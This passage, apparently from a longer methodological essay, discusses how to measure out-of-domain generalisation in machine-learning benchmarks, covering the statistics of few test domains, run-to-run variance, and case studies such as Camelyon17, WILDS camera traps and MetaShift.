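*Are nuclear masks all you need for improved out-of-domain generalisation?* (2024) trains tumour detectors on lymph node slides and tests them on lymph nodes from other hospitals and on primary breast tumours. The best method's accuracy is 91.8 percent on the lymph nodes and 78.8 percent on the breast tumours. The paper gives two possible explanations for the drop. The two groups of annotators may have used different criteria for what counts as tumour, or the tissues themselves may differ, since epithelial cells in a lymph node are almost certainly cancerous but in breast tissue can be benign. If the lymph node annotators relabelled a sample of the breast images, their rate of agreement with the existing labels would help decide between these explanations.

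### 6. Count domains, not examples

A benchmark with 100,000 test images from three hospitals has a sample of three for any claim about new hospitals. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true gap between domains, and *s* the standard deviation, from one example to the next, of the difference between the two models' results. With *K* test domains and *n* test examples in each, the standard error of the average gap is

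$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2}{K} + \frac{s^2}{Kn}}$$

Suppose τ is 8 points and *s* is 50 points. This value of *s* is about right for two models that differ in correctness on a quarter of the examples. With ten domains of 100 examples each, the standard error is 3.0 points. Using ten times as many examples per domain reduces it only to 2.6, while using twice as many domains with half the examples in each reduces it to 2.4. But using many small domains conflicts with the first step, because small domains make poor training sets. A reasonable compromise is to use a few large domains for the full table and many small ones for testing only.

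For the wheat data, Koh and colleagues list the mixed-to-test gap for each of the 21 overseas sessions. The gaps range from 1.2 to 31.0 points, with a mean of 13.7 and a standard deviation of 8.3. The standard error of the mean is therefore about 1.8, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 9.9 to 17.4.

That calculation treats the sessions as independent, but sessions from one site share soil, climate and often equipment. The four Kansas gaps all lie between 19.6 and 24.4. The interval widens when related sessions count as one:

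| Unit of analysis | Number | Mean gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographic session | 21 | 13.7 | 9.9 to 17.4 |
| Site | 7 | 13.1 | 5.9 to 20.3 |
| Research institute | 5 | 13.9 | 2.3 to 25.6 |

The drop is real on any of these counts, but its size on a new continent is much less certain than the published figure makes it look. With this much variation between sessions, estimating the average gap to within 5 points takes about 13 independent domains, and estimating it to within 3 points takes about 32.

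### Variation between training runs

Training the same network twice gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Koh and colleagues trained each wheat detector three times, and the average scores had standard deviations of 1.7 and 1.9 points. This variation between runs alone gives the average gap a standard error of about 1.5 points. The spread between sessions does not capture all of it, because a lucky run may do better on every session at once, so the full standard error is between 1.8 and 2.3 points. More runs reduce the uncertainty from training but not the uncertainty from having few domains.

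Models also vary more between runs under a shift. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, trained 1,000 identical networks on ImageNet and asked how much they differed in real quality, as opposed to luck on a finite test set. If each network's errors were independent from one test example to the next, the error rate on *n* examples would still vary between runs. Jordan subtracts that amount from the variance observed:

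$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\operatorname{Var}(\text{error rate}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{Var}(\text{error on example } i)\right)$$

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points between training runs, and independent errors would produce 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of 0.033 points, which is the real difference between the networks. For the ImageNet networks, this real difference was 0.034 points on ordinary validation images but 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings. An OOD score may therefore need more training runs than an ID score to reach the same precision, and a larger test set will not make up for having too few runs.

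### One test hospital

The tumour slides in WILDS, which come from the Camelyon17 dataset, have both problems. Koh and colleagues trained on slides from three Dutch hospitals, validated on a fourth and tested on a fifth, which they chose because its images looked the most distinctive. The average score was 93.2 percent on the training hospitals and 70.3 percent on the test hospital, with standard deviations of 5.2 and 6.4 points across ten training runs.

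If the two scores vary independently, the gap of 22.9 points has a standard error of 2.6, and the true average gap for this set of hospitals is probably between 17 and 28 points. That range does not apply to a sixth hospital. On the fourth hospital, the same models scored 84.9 percent, a gap of 8.3 points, although this score is somewhat inflated because Koh and colleagues stopped training when accuracy there peaked. An interval for the average hospital based on these two gaps would run from −77 to 108 points, which is too wide to be useful.

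The mixed reference, with one slide from the test hospital, is also uncertain. Its accuracy of 82.9 percent has a standard deviation of 9.8 points, so its lead of about 12 points over the original model could be anywhere from 4 to 20 points. Koh and colleagues therefore ask for ten runs, instead of the usual three, from anyone who submits results on this dataset. With three runs each, two equally good methods would differ by more than 5 points about one time in three.

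*Are nuclear masks all you need?* uses the same slides but trains on each hospital in turn, with ten runs each, and tests on the other four. Its method trains the network to focus on the shape and arrangement of cell nuclei. L2D, the closest competing method, generates restyled training images. The table shows accuracy on the other hospitals, and the last three columns give results when training also included random colour changes and blurring.

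| Training hospital | Ordinary training | With colour changes | L2D | Nuclei method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.8 | 93.1 | 94.3 | 91.8 |
| 1 | 65.9 | 78.9 | 87.6 | 92.2 |
| 2 | 64.1 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 92.9 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 74.8 | 83.4 | 90.4 |
| 4 | 53.8 | 91.3 | 92.3 | 91.7 |
| Average | 62.4 | 85.5 | 89.1 | 91.8 |

Training only on hospital 0 would have made L2D look better by 2.5 points, and training only on hospital 3 would have made the nuclei method look better by 7. Hospital 4 is the worst training set without colour changes and the second best with them.

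The study reports a p-value of 0.00002 for the nuclei method's lead over L2D, which is about what one gets by treating each method's 50 training runs as independent samples. With the five hospitals as the sample, the same test gives a p-value of about 0.2. The nuclei method may well be better, since it wins by a wide margin on three hospitals and loses narrowly on two, but five hospitals are too few to establish this.

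*MorphGen* (2025) also trains on each of the five hospitals separately, which is a clear improvement on a single split. Publishing the score for each pair of training and test hospitals would be better still, because an average over four test hospitals doesn't show which of them are hard.

### When random assignment is enough

Designers who assign many domains to training or test at random can skip the reference models, since neither group should then be harder. Chance differences remain. If the ease of domains has a standard deviation of $\sigma_b$, the difference in average ease between the two groups has a standard deviation of

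$$\sigma_b \sqrt{\frac{1}{K_{\text{train}}} + \frac{1}{K_{\text{test}}}}$$

If $\sigma_b$ is 15 points, this is 2.4 points with 200 training and 50 test domains, and 17 points with three training hospitals and one test hospital.

The 8,421 code repositories in WILDS are enough for random assignment. The 323 camera traps are less clearly enough, as the validation set, a second random group of traps, shows. The model's accuracy was 75.7 percent on held-out photographs from its training traps.

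| Score | Held-out photographs, training traps | Validation traps | Test traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.7 | 62.7 | 71.6 |
| Macro F1 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.0 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 score over species, so a rare animal counts as much as a common one. Accuracy drops 13 points on one random group of traps and 4 on the other, while macro F1 drops about 10 and 16, so which group is harder depends on the metric. Koh and colleagues attribute some of this to differences between traps in the mix of species and the share of photographs with no animal. They expect the 16-point macro F1 gap to remain in a test-to-test comparison because it is so large, but they recommend checking.

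Randomly assigning domains to training and test is also suitable only when the model will be used on more domains of the same kind. It cannot measure a shift from cell lines to liver or from Europe to North America, because those shifts exist only when the training and test domains come from different populations.

### Keeping the test data fixed

Another design keeps one test set fixed and changes only the training data. For this purpose, Liang and Zou (*MetaShift*, 2022) built 12,868 sets of pictures from Visual Genome, a collection whose annotators recorded every object in each picture. Each set shows one kind of object in one context, such as dogs with benches. Two sets are close if they share many pictures. Their overlap is the number of shared pictures divided by the size of the smaller set, so sets of 80 and 50 with 40 in common have an overlap of 0.8. Liang and Zou use these overlaps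 to link the sets into a network, then calculate the distance between any two sets from their positions in it.

In one experiment, a classifier has to tell cats from dogs. The test set is always the same 129 photographs of dogs with shelves. The training set always has 400 images and shows cats with sofas or beds, and only the contexts of its dogs change.

| Dogs in the training set appear with | Distance from the test set | Accuracy |
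|---|---|---|
| cabinets and beds | 0.44 | 84.4% |
| bags and boxes | 0.71 | 60.5% |
| benches and bikes | 1.12 | 35.7% |
| boats and surfboards | 1.43 | 24.0% |

Every row uses the same test photographs, so their difficulty can't explain the 60-point fall. At the larger distances, the classifier does worse than chance, probably because it has learned to associate indoor scenes with cats.

The design shares the weakness of any test-to-test comparison, since the four training sets of dogs may differ in training value as well as distance. For example, dogs in boats may be small and hard to see. Testing all four classifiers on a second set, of dogs in outdoor scenes, would help to separate these effects, because a classifier trained on a poor set should do badly there too. Liang and Zou also don't include a training set at distance zero, which would contain dogs from other photographs with shelves.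 And because the test set contains only dogs, a classifier that answers "dog" too often would look robust, which adding cats with shelves would prevent.

The paper uses the same idea for subpopulation shift. It kept the training set at 1,700 images and used a fixed, balanced test set, while reducing the share of indoor dogs and outdoor cats in training from 12 percent to 6 and then 1. With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst group fell from 71.5 percent to 70.1 and then 56.2, so most of the drop came in the last step.

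In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a fixed test distribution in which every combination of attributes, such as shape, colour and size, is equally common. They then distort the training data. A colour may almost always appear with one shape, be rare, or be missing, and two or three such distortions can occur together. They also train a network on undistorted data, which gives a true test-to-test reference. The method is harder to apply to real-world data because it needs images labelled for several attributes, and for three real-world datasets, including Camelyon17, Jeon and colleagues had to use the official splits. Koh and colleagues warn that robustness to constructed shifts may not carry over to real ones.

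### What benchmarks of 2025 and 2026 control

Recent benchmarks control more of the differences between training and test data than earlier ones did, but rarely all of them. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict trajectories, divides one existing collection into familiar and unusual scenarios and withholds the unusual ones for testing. Format and data quality stay the same, which removes the kind of processing fault that distorted the contest on genomic signals. But unusual scenarios may be harder to predict even for a model trained on them, so the paper's claim that the split makes "the induced shift the only variation" is too strong. Training a reference model on some of the withheld scenarios and testing it on the others would test for this added difficulty, and it requires no new data.

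*SIMSHIFT* (2025) covers neural networks that stand in for physics simulations, such as simulations of the stresses in an electric motor. It defines easy, medium and hard shifts along the most important input parameter and confirms the ranking by measuring how far the source and target outputs diverge. This divergence measures how different the two domains are, but not how much performance a model loses by moving between them. A simulator can produce correct answers for any parameter value, so training reference models on the target domain would take only computing time.

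*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) compares nine training methods that combine several kinds of input. All nine get the same data splits, network, and tuning budget of the default settings plus ten random trials. The benchmark selects models using only the training domains and repeats each chosen configuration three times.

| Benchmark | What it holds constant | What can still distort a gap |
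|---|---|---|
| *ControlledShifts* | data source, format and quality | difficulty of the withheld scenarios |
| *SIMSHIFT* | the simulated task and the parameter that shifts | difficulty of the target parameter range |
| *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* | splits, networks, tuning and validation rule | difficulty of the test domains |
| Jeon and colleagues | the test distribution, in five of eight datasets | training value of the distorted data |
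| *Benchmarking community drug response prediction models* | data splits for every model | unequal dataset sizes and test difficulty |

A ban on target data is right for the competing methods, but it need not apply to a reference model, which does not compete.

### When nobody can label training data from the test domains

Designers who can label only a test set should still use several test domains and publish the score for each, with the number of examples and the spread of scores across training runs. They can relabel a sample of the test examples to estimate noise ceilings, and report the share of each class so that readers can correct for rare positives. Reweighting shared examples, or comparing the model with other models or with people, gives partial evidence about difficulty.

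Benchmark builders may also be able to train on part of the test set. They can split each test domain in half, train a reference model on the original training data plus one half, test it on the other, and then repeat with the halves swapped. Every test example is then scored by a reference model that did not train on it. These reference models are usually too weak, so their lead over the original model is a conservative estimate of the performance lost to the shift. This holds only if related examples stay in the same half.

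Without a reference model trained on the target domain, the designer should call the result a train-to-train gap, not the effect of the shift. A small or negative gap is not evidence of robustness, because the test domains may be easy. For Camelyon17, the designer could report that accuracy fell from 93 percent on held-out images from three hospitals to 70 percent at another hospital, chosen because its images looked unusual, and that individual training runs varied by about 6 points.
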